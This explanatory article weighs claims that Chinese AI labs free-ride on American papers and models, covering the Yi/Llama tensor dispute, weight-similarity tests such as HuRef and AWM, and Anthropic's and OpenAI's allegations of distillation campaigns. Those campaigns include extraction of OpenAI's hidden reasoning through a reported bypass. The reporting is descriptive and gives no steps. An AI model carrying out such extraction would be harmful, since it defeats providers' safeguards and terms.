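# Do Chinese AI labs depend on US papers and open models? The evidence

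## The free-riding claim and the dispute over 01.AI's Yi model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. A good deal of knowledge passes between the two countries because computer scientists usually publish their papers openly and some companies give away finished models. Critics in the United States say that Chinese companies free-ride on this openness and owe their progress mainly to research that American labs pay for and publish.

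The weak form of the free-riding claim is that Chinese labs use published American work. Anyone can confirm this from the reference list of a Chinese technical paper, and Chinese labs do not deny it. The strong form is that without that work they would be far behind where they are now. Supporting it requires evidence of what Chinese labs would have done otherwise, such as how soon they would have found the same method themselves or whether they could have learned it from someone else.

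The New York Times came close to the strong form in February 2024, when Mozur, Liu and Metz (2024), in *China’s Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*, wrote that Chinese companies were "relying almost entirely on underlying systems from the United States". One of their sources, the investor Jenny Xiao, thought little of the models that Chinese companies built from scratch and said that many firms adapted Western ones instead. (The same article names Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and a start-up linked to Tsinghua University as building models from scratch, which sits awkwardly with "almost entirely".)

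American politicians later made a harsher charge against DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report by the House Select Committee on China, said that DeepSeek's model "appears to have been built using stolen U.S. technology". When it announced the report, the committee referred to material unlawfully obtained from American AI models (House Select Committee on China, 2025). OpenAI and its backer Microsoft had already made a similar accusation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Theft is a different complaint from free-riding, however, because reading a paper is not stealing it.

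Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, accepts much of the criticism as a description of the past. In a July 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that China "should gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding". He said that for thirty years Chinese firms had waited for a Western-led technical community to produce better hardware and software, and had concentrated on making money from applications. When the interviewer remarked that most Chinese companies copied the architecture of Meta's Llama models, Liang called this reasonable for a company that wants a product quickly, but not for one that wants to reach the frontier.

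Liang also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. This is only one man's estimate, but it bears on the strong form of the claim because Chinese labs could read everything American labs had published by then and still had this gap. In 2026 Liang still expected America to keep its lead in capability for now while China pushed down the price, according to leaked minutes of an investor meeting described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

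### What one lab can take from another

Almost every large language model uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward step then processes each list separately. A model's architecture specifies which mathematical operations it performs, in what order and at what size. A model with this architecture produces gibberish until it is trained.

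A model's weights are the billions of numbers within its architecture that training sets and that hold what the model has learned. Developers start with random weights and adjust them in tiny steps to improve the model's predictions, which is expensive. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported about 1.04 million hours of graphics-processor time for a model with 34 billion weights. A lab that downloads trained weights benefits from all that computation, while one that copies only the architecture still has to train its own. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, run the model and train it further.

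Two labs that train the same architecture on different text end up with different models. A long training run on general text, starting from random weights, produces a base model. Developers then usually fine-tune it, training the existing weights further for a narrower purpose such as conversation. A lab that fine-tunes somebody else's base model skips nearly all of the training. 01.AI, the Chinese start-up behind the Yi models, reported in its technical report, *Yi* (2024), that it trained its base models on 3.1 trillion tokens. To turn them into chatbots, it ran 300 steps of 64 examples, each at most 4,096 tokens long. The total is no more than 79 million tokens, roughly a forty-thousandth of the base run.

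Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only the ability to query the stronger model, not access to its weights or a paper about it. The accusations against DeepSeek are mainly about distillation.

A model's lineage is the record of which earlier models its weights or design came from. The argument over Yi became confused because people switched back and forth between discussing its design and discussing its weights.

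### Two renamed tensors

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had worked at Google and Microsoft, founded 01.AI in Beijing in 2023. In early November that year, the company released Yi-34B, an open-weight base model with 34 billion parameters, and a smaller model, Yi-6B. Yi-34B soon led a ranking of open models. According to PYMNTS, Lee told Bloomberg that Llama 2 had been "the gold standard" and that 01.AI wanted to offer "a superior alternative".

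A user named ehartford then posted a polite request on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The user wrote that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors, which are named blocks of numbers in the model file. "input_layernorm" had become "ln1", and "post_attention_layernorm" had become "ln2". Programs find tensors by name, so tools written for Llama did not work properly with Yi, and ehartford asked 01.AI to go back to Llama's names. Another user checked the changes one such program had needed to run Yi and found no other difference in architecture. Yi's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, was new and had a vocabulary twice as large as Llama's.

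Richard Lin, who directed open-source work on the Yi team, agreed to the change and apologised. He explained that the team had renamed parts of the code during its experiments and had forgotten to change them back before release. By then the Chinese press was criticising the company. 01.AI told Chinese outlets that Yi drew on public results and on the proven structure of GPT, according to TechNode. It also denied intending to hide the model's source, in a reply published in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. Hartford, the user who had started the dispute, told the same newspaper that open-source developers routinely share architectures, but a Hangzhou entrepreneur compared the omission to using a research paper without citing it. That criticism seems fair, but it is about credit and doesn't show how much of Yi's performance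 came from Llama.

Users of the site also argued over Meta's licence. JosephusCheung pointed out that the Llama 2 licence covers software for running the model as well as the weights, and that it forbids using any of this to improve other language models. On this reading, if Yi ran on Llama's code, either 01.AI was in breach or Yi was a derivative of Llama, which would need Meta's permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users. ehartford answered that the licence covered the trained weights and that nobody can own a network's architecture. A contributor to Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to run models, then wrote that the library's own Llama code does not fall under Meta's licence, so renaming the tensors would not bring Yi under it. After the renaming, JosephusCheung asked in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives* whether Yi now counted as a derivative.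 01.AI replied that the new label in its settings file, "LlamaForCausalLM", meant that the two models shared an architecture and did not make Yi a derivative.

Three months later, Mozur and colleagues made Yi the opening example of their article. They wrote that some of 01.AI's technology had come from Llama and that the company "then built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data". A reader without a technical background would take this to mean that 01.AI had fine-tuned Meta's model. Lee's emailed statement, further down in the article, contradicts that reading. He said 01.AI had used Llama's architecture "like most other A.I. companies" but had trained its model from scratch, with its own data and algorithms.

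### Where Llama 2's design came from

EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases open models, answered the newspaper in detail, without addressing the wider question of competition between the US and China. It argued that the reporters had misread the Hugging Face discussion. A tensor's name has no effect on what the model does. EleutherAI wrote that mismatched names are a common nuisance in open releases and that several of its own early models had them. It then reviewed the differences between Llama 2 and the 2017 transformer and found that Meta had invented none of them.

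One departure lies in the feed-forward step. In the original transformer this step multiplies a token's list of numbers by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero and multiplies by another matrix. Noam Shazeer of Google proposed several replacements in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), among them SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

x is the token's list of numbers; W, V and W₂ are matrices of weights; ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry; and Swish is a smooth curve that replaces the cut at zero. So one product controls how much of the other gets through. EleutherAI calls the gain in quality slight.

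Grouped-query attention also came from Google. Attention runs many "heads" in parallel, each comparing a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine which of their values to use. When a model writes text, it must reload all the stored keys and values for every new token, which slows it down. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) lets groups of query heads share one set of keys and values. With eight groups, the time per sample in one of Google's larger models fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while its average score on seven tasks slipped only from 47.2 to 47.1. The method extends Shazeer's 2019 idea of having all heads share a single set. In Yi-34B, 56 query heads share eight sets, which cuts the stored keys and values to a seventh.

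Llama encodes word order with rotary position embeddings, a method that researchers at the Chinese firm Zhuiyi Technology introduced in 2021. The method rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that a comparison of two tokens depends on the distance between them. EleutherAI helped popularise the technique in the West, and most large language models now use it.

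The two tensors that 01.AI renamed belong to the part of the design called pre-normalisation, which several groups helped develop. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a model to keep them in a steady range. The 2017 paper placed it after each attention and feed-forward step, and pre-normalisation moves it in front. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong, Yang and colleagues from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Nankai University and Microsoft Research explained why this helps. They proved that in the original arrangement, the first corrections to the weights near the output are large enough to upset training, so developers have to begin with a warm-up of very small steps. Without the warm-up, a German-to-English translation model scored 8.45 on the standard measure instead of about 34. Moving normalisation in front made the warm-up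 unnecessary. Xiong and colleagues credited earlier groups with the arrangement itself.

Meta never pretended otherwise. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, the paper on the first generation of the family, gave the source of inspiration for each change. EleutherAI's conclusion, that Llama 2 gave 01.AI no idea it could not have found elsewhere, therefore holds for each component taken singly. It is less convincing for the combination. Researchers have published many modifications of the transformer, and a company that wants to train a large model has to know which of them work together and with what settings. Meta paid to find out. The figures that Meta and 01.AI published suggest that 01.AI made use of the answer:

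| | LLaMA 6.7B | Yi-6B | LLaMA 32.5B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 60 | 60 |
| Numbers per token (width) | 4,096 | 4,096 | 6,656 | 7,168 |
| Query heads | 32 | 32 | 52 | 56 |
| Key-value heads | 32 | 4 | 52 | 8 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Training tokens | 1.0 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 3.1 trillion |

Yi and LLaMA have the same layer counts and learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. 01.AI ran its own architectural experiments, and it gave even its small model grouped-query attention, which Meta had used only in its larger ones. But one of the "modifications" 01.AI lists, a narrower feed-forward step, is the same reduction Meta had already made in LLaMA. Nobody has measured how much time and money these ready-made settings saved 01.AI.

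The table also helps test the suspicion that Yi contains Meta's weights. LLaMA 32.5B has a width of 6,656 and Yi-34B has a width of 7,168, so 01.AI could not simply have loaded LLaMA's weights into Yi-34B and continued training. Meta trained a Llama 2 model of nearly the same size as Yi-34B but did not release it with the others. The sizes are less conclusive for Yi-6B because its width and depth match those of LLaMA 6.7B. Ainslie and colleagues had also shown how to convert a finished model to grouped-query attention with 5 per cent of the original training. Ruling out borrowed weights in Yi-6B would require comparing the weights themselves.

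### What Meta kept back and what 01.AI built

Competitors get much less help with data. Touvron and colleagues disclosed little more about Llama 2's training set than that it was a new mix of publicly available text, contained no material from Meta's own services, and came to 2 trillion tokens. Meta released a file that defines the architecture, so that people can run the model, but not the code and infrastructure it had used to train it. EleutherAI takes this secrecy as a sign that the competitive advantage lies in what Meta withheld. That argument is good for Llama 2 but weaker for the first LLaMA, because Meta had published that model's data recipe in some detail: 67 per cent filtered web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, 15 per cent from another cleaned web collection, and the rest from code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site.

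01.AI says in *Yi* that it put most of its effort into data. Its engineers started from Common Crawl and used simple rules to remove garbled, repetitive and very short documents. They then trained programs to score the remaining pages for quality, coherence and safety, partly because the rules missed much of the pornography and gambling on Chinese pages. Next they grouped similar documents, discarded the low-quality groups and deleted duplicates. For the chat models, they wrote and checked fewer than 10,000 dialogues by hand. They also built a system that spreads training over several computing clusters and restarts it after hardware failures.

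EleutherAI slightly overstated 01.AI's independence when it wrote that the company had to build its data pipeline and training infrastructure from scratch. 01.AI identified languages with CCNet, a tool from Facebook researchers that Meta had also used for LLaMA. It removed duplicates with a procedure from the developers of Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, and its fine-tuning system could run on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. All of this work was public and much of it was American, so the weak form of the free-riding claim is plainly true of Yi, even leaving Llama aside.

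The strong form of the free-riding claim has less support. In 01.AI's tests, Yi-34B scored 76.3 on MMLU, a broad exam in English, against 69.7 for a Llama 2 model twice its size. Yi led 83.7 to 53.3 on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart, but trailed 32.1 to 38.4 in programming. A shared architecture cannot explain these differences. The more likely causes are Yi's longer training and its data, which were bilingual and deliberately included little code and mathematics.

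01.AI has acknowledged that it based Yi's model code on Meta's Llama implementation, and it has praised the Llama design for its stability and reliable training. It also thanked the Transformer and Llama communities because they "reduce the efforts required to build from scratch" and make it possible to use the same tools. ehartford had asked for Llama's names to be restored so that developers could run and fine-tune Yi with the tools they already used for Llama.

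## What Chinese models took from American ones: designs, weights and outputs

Other Chinese labs also drew on Llama in 2023. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, that many Chinese labs at first built "on top of Meta's open-weight Llama model and its architecture". The phrase covers both reusing Llama's weights and adopting its design, and they link to an example of each. Chinese-LLaMA's developers took Meta's weights and trained them further on Chinese text, while 01.AI says it took only the design for Yi. Most of the recent accusations are about distillation instead.

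### From Llama's design to DeepSeek's

Alibaba wrote in its first report on its Qwen models, in 2023, that it had adopted the approach of Meta's LLaMA with some modifications. DeepSeek wrote in its first language-model report, in January 2024, that the details of its design largely followed LLaMA's, though its larger model had 95 layers, compared with 80 in Meta's nearest equivalent. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also counts Baichuan-7B and InternLM-7B, two other Chinese models of that year, among those with architectures similar to LLaMA's.

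By 2025 many Chinese developers had adopted the mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the single feed-forward step in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so the model can have many weights while doing little computation per token. The idea came from outside China. Google researchers tried it on language models in 2017, and the French company Mistral later used it in its Mixtral model. Meinhardt and colleagues single out DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 as a particularly effective version, with finer-grained experts and some that process every token. They link the design's popularity in China to American export controls on chips, which leave developers there short of computing power.

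Other Chinese labs then followed DeepSeek much as 01.AI had followed Meta. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, gave its Kimi K2 model of July 2025 61 layers, the same number as DeepSeek-V3. Kimi K2 also used DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses what a model keeps in memory about earlier text. But Moonshot raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384 and cut the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. Z.ai, another Beijing company, adopted DeepSeek's attention methods for GLM-5 in 2026.

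Chinese labs seem to start from the best published design they can find, whoever published it. All these models are still transformers, so they still build on Google's 2017 paper. The closer reliance on Meta's version of the transformer lasted about two years.

### Comparing weights

A shared design leaves open whether a lab also reused the weights. With open-weight models, anyone can check. Write out all the weights of one model as a long list, a, and those of the other model, in the same order, as a list b. Then treat the lists as arrows in a space with billions of dimensions and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

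cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 100 per cent if the arrows point the same way and close to zero if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so it hardly turns the arrow. Two separate training runs start from different random weights, and their arrows end up pointing in unrelated directions.

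Zeng and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B in this way with fourteen other models of the same size. The ten known descendants of LLaMA all scored above 99.5 per cent. One of them, Chinese-LLaMA, scored 99.68 per cent even after extensive further training in a new language. The Chinese models Baichuan and InternLM scored below 1 per cent. Llama 2, a useful control because Meta trained it from scratch, scored 1.51 per cent. The weights of Baichuan and InternLM are therefore no more similar to LLaMA's than Llama 2's are.

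The table shows these results beside those of AWM, a 2025 test that measures similarity differently and uses Llama 2 as its reference. Vicuna is an American chatbot that its developers fine-tuned first from LLaMA and later from Llama 2.

| Model | HuRef: similarity to LLaMA-7B (%) | AWM: similarity to Llama 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 99.80 | 99.95 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 99.68 | – |
| Baichuan-7B | 0.83 | 0.58 |
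| InternLM-7B | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-7B | – | 0.19 |
| Meta's other generation | 1.51 | 0.81 |

A high score points to inherited weights, because a shared design and similar data can't produce one alone. Zeng and colleagues trained four small models with the same architecture, data and settings, changing only the random starting point. Compared with one another on a variant of the measure, the models scored between 2.08 and 2.40 per cent.

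Zeng and colleagues tried to disguise a copy of LLaMA by fine-tuning it on the data for Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot, with a penalty for resembling the original. By the time the similarity had fallen to 97 per cent, the average score on eight benchmarks had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3, and at 87 per cent scores were close to chance. An easier disguise is to reorder the units inside a layer, together with the weights attached to them, which scrambles the list of numbers without changing the model's answers. HuRef therefore also compares certain products of weight matrices in which the reordering cancels out. On this second measure Chinese-LLaMA still scored 93.57 per cent, against 0.32 for Baichuan and 0.03 for InternLM.

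On the second measure, the average similarity across 28 models that Zeng and colleagues regard as independently trained was 0.38 per cent, but two of Meta's OPT models scored 46 per cent against each other. A middling score would therefore need more investigation before anyone called it copying.

Long further training is a more serious problem for HuRef. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training a general Qwen model on another 5.5 trillion tokens, and HuRef barely detects that the two are related. Baichuan could in principle score low on HuRef even if it had been built from Llama in the same way. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same Shanghai laboratory, addresses this with a method that uses the tokens two models share to undo any shuffling, then compares their attention matrices with a measure that ignores rotations. The method correctly separated 60 pairs of parent and descendant,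 including Qwen2.5-Coder and its parent, from 90 unrelated pairs. Baichuan, InternLM and Qwen still scored below 1 per cent against both generations of Llama. The newer Qwen3-14B scored 0.41 per cent against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The choice of test matters. REEF, an earlier method, compares models' internal activity rather than their weights. When Zeng and colleagues tried it on models with no common ancestry, it rated Baichuan-7B and Mistral-7B 78.5 per cent similar. Someone relying on REEF alone could easily have wrongly accused Baichuan of theft.

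*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, Stanford, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model descends from another. The test matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to match its counterpart, whereas the matches between unrelated models come out in random order. The test can therefore give the exact probability of seeing such a result by chance. Among 21 models with Llama 2's architecture, it found all 69 related pairs. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2, so Chinese labs are not the only ones to have reused Meta's weights.

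Neither HuRef nor AWM includes Yi, so they do not show whether Yi-6B contains any of Meta's weights. Checking with AWM should take less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. The two studies also leave out the large models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. In the Chinese models they cover, they find inherited American weights only where the developers had said so, sometimes in the model's name.

One of the more prominent disputes over model weights in 2025 was between Chinese companies. An anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two. Huawei's AI laboratory replied that it had not built Pangu Pro by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. HonestAGI's test is coarser than HuRef or AWM because it compares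 a few summary statistics for each layer instead of the weights themselves. Zeng and colleagues cite this dispute alongside another recent controversy, in which a user accused an American student project, Llama 3-V, of taking work from the Chinese model MiniCPM.

### Training on American answers

Weight tests cannot detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent even if one learned from the other's outputs, because the model that learned started from its own random weights. Evidence of distillation therefore comes mainly from the American companies' usage records and Chinese publications.

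Distillation is an ordinary technique. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading American AI companies, counts it as authorised when a company distils its own model or an open model whose licence permits it. The dispute is about closed models, which customers can query but not download. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls distillation adversarial when it is "systematic and unauthorized". OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, though breaking those terms is not necessarily illegal.

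Developers outside China have also trained models on ChatGPT's outputs. According to HuRef's list of models, Baize was trained on 100,000 dialogues generated by ChatGPT, and Falcon-40B-Instruct, from the United Arab Emirates, was trained on a mixture that included Baize's data.

This evidence does not fit the free-riding claim well. American labs chose to publish their papers and give away their open models, and they sell access to their closed models under conditions. If Chinese labs gained a lot from distilling the closed models, they gained it from products rather than open research, and American labs would not stop it by publishing less.

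Anthropic has released the most detailed figures on distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, compiles the figures Anthropic disclosed in February and June 2026. Just Security, a law and policy publication, describes what three of the companies wanted. "Agentic" work means carrying out multi-step tasks, usually with software tools.

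| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills reportedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, evaluating answers |

These are Anthropic's allegations, and SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified the counts, which also cover different periods. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives some grounds for naming the companies. It says that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted that company's public product plans, and that Anthropic spotted the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

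DeepSeek has drawn the harshest political criticism, yet its 150,000 exchanges are less than a hundredth of Alibaba's 28.8 million. DeepSeek reportedly had Claude grade answers so that its own model could learn from the grades. 150,000 exchanges is a lot compared with the fewer than 10,000 dialogues that 01.AI used to turn Yi into a chatbot, but very little compared with the data used to train a base model. Even if each of Alibaba's exchanges ran to 5,000 tokens, they would total about 144 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the text on which 01.AI trained Yi. Distillation on this scale would mostly help with fine-tuning.

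### The charges against Moonshot

In July 2026 the dispute moved to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, which American officials linked to distillation and intellectual-property theft. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, saying it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model produces before its answer and that OpenAI hides from users. This reasoning is more useful to a competitor than the answer alone because it can reveal how the model reached that answer. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reported that the campaign involved 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts. OpenAI blamed people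 associated with Moonshot for part of the activity, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that it offered no hard evidence for that link.

Some support has come from outside the company. A study by eight researchers from seven institutions suggested that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from leading American models, and it also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*.

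The extraction campaign that OpenAI detected is a poor explanation for Kimi K3, because OpenAI first saw the activity in the first week of July and experts were already arguing about the finished model by 23 July. Earlier extraction that OpenAI missed could have contributed, and so could the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot.

### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents from Chinese organisations. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

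In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents to teach a smaller model to make such plans.

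This evidence is firmer than the American companies' attributions because the researchers published it under their own names. It also establishes less, since in each of these cases the developers added particular skills to an existing model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to teams because they could pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation in general but does not tell companies to distil American models.

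US Commerce Department representatives raised the matter with Chinese officials at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

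### How much distillation explains

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The argument that distillation has a large effect rests partly on computing power. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that export controls have left China with a large and growing computing deficit. A lab with too few chips has more to gain from training on answers that another lab's model has already produced. But CNAS also says that Chinese developers smuggle chips and use hardware abroad, both of which would narrow the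 gap without distillation.

SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. Its figures are approximate because it read them off a chart. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a lead of 5. The gap may be smaller still in particular areas. Anthropic has warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivals Anthropic's own Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

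The timing fits poorly with Washington's view. Most of the narrowing came before January 2025, so it cannot have been caused by the largest campaign on record, Alibaba's, which ran from April to June 2026 and makes up well over half of Anthropic's total exchanges. Earlier distillation may still have contributed. OpenAI has told Congress that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs, and some early distillation may have gone unnoticed.

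American open models are an even less likely source of the recent gains. Meinhardt and colleagues report that on 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. They warn that developers can game such rankings. But if the order is even roughly right, Chinese labs had little left to gain from American weights by then, and the models that were still better than their own were mainly closed.

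SCSP, which wants stronger protection against distillation, concedes that "Convergence does not establish causation" and recognises Chinese engineering gains. Benchmark scores cannot separate those gains from the effect of training on American models' outputs. Measuring that effect directly would require two training runs that were identical except that only one included the outputs. Chinese labs are best placed to do this but have little reason to publish the result.

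## What citations, joint papers and researchers' careers show

A lab can also learn from American research without using a model's weights or outputs, by reading papers or hiring the people who wrote them. Citations, lists of co-authors and researchers' past employers leave a public record of this learning. Some studies of these records describe two research communities that largely ignore each other, while others find that Chinese researchers rely heavily on American work. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much citation is normal.

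### Correcting for size

A country that publishes more papers will receive more citations even if nobody prefers its work. China's share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5 per cent in 2000 to nearly 36 per cent in 2025, according to Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*. Growth on that scale would raise the number of citations to Chinese papers whatever anyone thought of them. Researchers correct for this by dividing the citations they observe by the number they would expect if authors picked papers at random:

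ratio = observed citations / expected citations

The expected number is the citing country's total citations multiplied by the cited country's share of all papers. A ratio above 1 suggests a preference for that country's work, and a ratio below 1 means authors cite it less than expected.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Country A has published 600 of the 1,000 papers in a field, country B 300, and the rest of the world 100. Authors in B make 1,000 citations, of which 450 go to A, 450 to B and 100 elsewhere. If they chose papers at random, they would cite A 600 times and B 300 times. The ratios of actual to expected citations are therefore 450/600 = 0.75 for A and 450/300 = 1.5 for B, so B's authors under-cite A and favour their own country even though they cite both equally often. Suppose B then grows until A and B each have 45 per cent of the papers, and B's authors now give A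 400 of every 1,000 citations. The raw count for A has fallen from 450 to 400, but the ratio has risen from 0.75 to 400/450 = 0.89.

Something similar has happened in China. Chinese papers get more than half of their citations from other Chinese papers, a share that is still rising and that some observers take as a sign of insularity. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, tested this on more than 44 million papers from all the sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They shuffled the citation links at random ten times, keeping the publication years and the number of citations that each paper made and received. Most of the rise also appeared in the shuffled networks. Chinese authors still cited Chinese work more than chance would predict, but this preference has weakened for about fifteen years, while the American one has stayed stable.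 Relative to what is available at home, then, Chinese scientists have been turning outwards. (Outwards includes Europe and Japan as well as America.)

Correcting citation counts for size cannot show why an author cited a paper. Authors cite some papers because their work depended on the methods in them, and others as a courtesy to a colleague or likely reviewer. Citation counts also miss methods that companies keep secret. Hung suggests that America's share of AI papers has fallen partly because researchers moved to company labs, whose work is less likely to appear in publication databases.

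### Who cites whom

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) studied citations at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in *One Venue, Two Conferences*. They began with 9,460 papers from 2012 to 2021 and looked up the authors' institutions in the AMiner database. They excluded papers whose authors AMiner did not list, the labs of multinational companies, and papers with authors from more than one region. That left 1,792 papers from China, the United States and Europe.

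| | American papers | Chinese papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations made by Chinese institutions | 34% | 21% |
| Share of citations made by American institutions | 41% | 9% |
| Share of papers in the sample | 60% | 34% |

Zhao and colleagues compared the citation shares with the sample shares in the bottom row. The ratio is 34/60 = 0.57 for Chinese citations of American work and 9/34 = 0.26 for American citations of Chinese work, so they concluded that each country under-cites the other. But by the same measure, American authors also under-cite American papers (0.68) and Chinese authors under-cite Chinese ones (0.62). The expected shares are too high in all four cases, presumably because many of the cited papers came from other regions or had no identifiable institution. Cited papers can also be older than the papers citing them, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and older papers are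 less likely to be Chinese.

Reading down the columns avoids this problem because it compares how often two groups of authors cite the same papers. American papers receive 34 per cent of Chinese authors' citations and 41 per cent of American authors' citations, so Chinese authors give them about four fifths of the share that Americans do. Chinese papers receive 9 per cent of American authors' citations and 21 per cent of Chinese authors' citations, so Americans give them less than half the share that Chinese authors do. The divide runs in both directions but is much wider on the American side.

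This brings the NeurIPS result close to that of *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 39.35 million papers from 2000 to 2022 across all the sciences, not just AI, and used a statistical model that accounts for distance and for how much each city publishes. Both countries strongly preferred to cite their own work. Chinese authors also tended to cite American research far more than the reverse, and American authors showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese research. The pattern held across disciplines.

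Wu and colleagues found that other countries also cite American work more than the model predicts, and Chinese work less. Heavy citation of American papers is therefore poor evidence that China in particular is free-riding. American neglect of Chinese papers is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect the papers' quality, habit or different interests. As an example of different interests, Zhao and colleagues point to software that tracks people through video, an active field in China that many North American researchers avoid because of concerns about surveillance.

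The NeurIPS study has a more serious limitation as evidence in the dispute over Chinese AI companies. Zhao and colleagues excluded multinational companies' labs, including those of Google, Meta, Tencent and Alibaba. Their data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT or DeepSeek existed.

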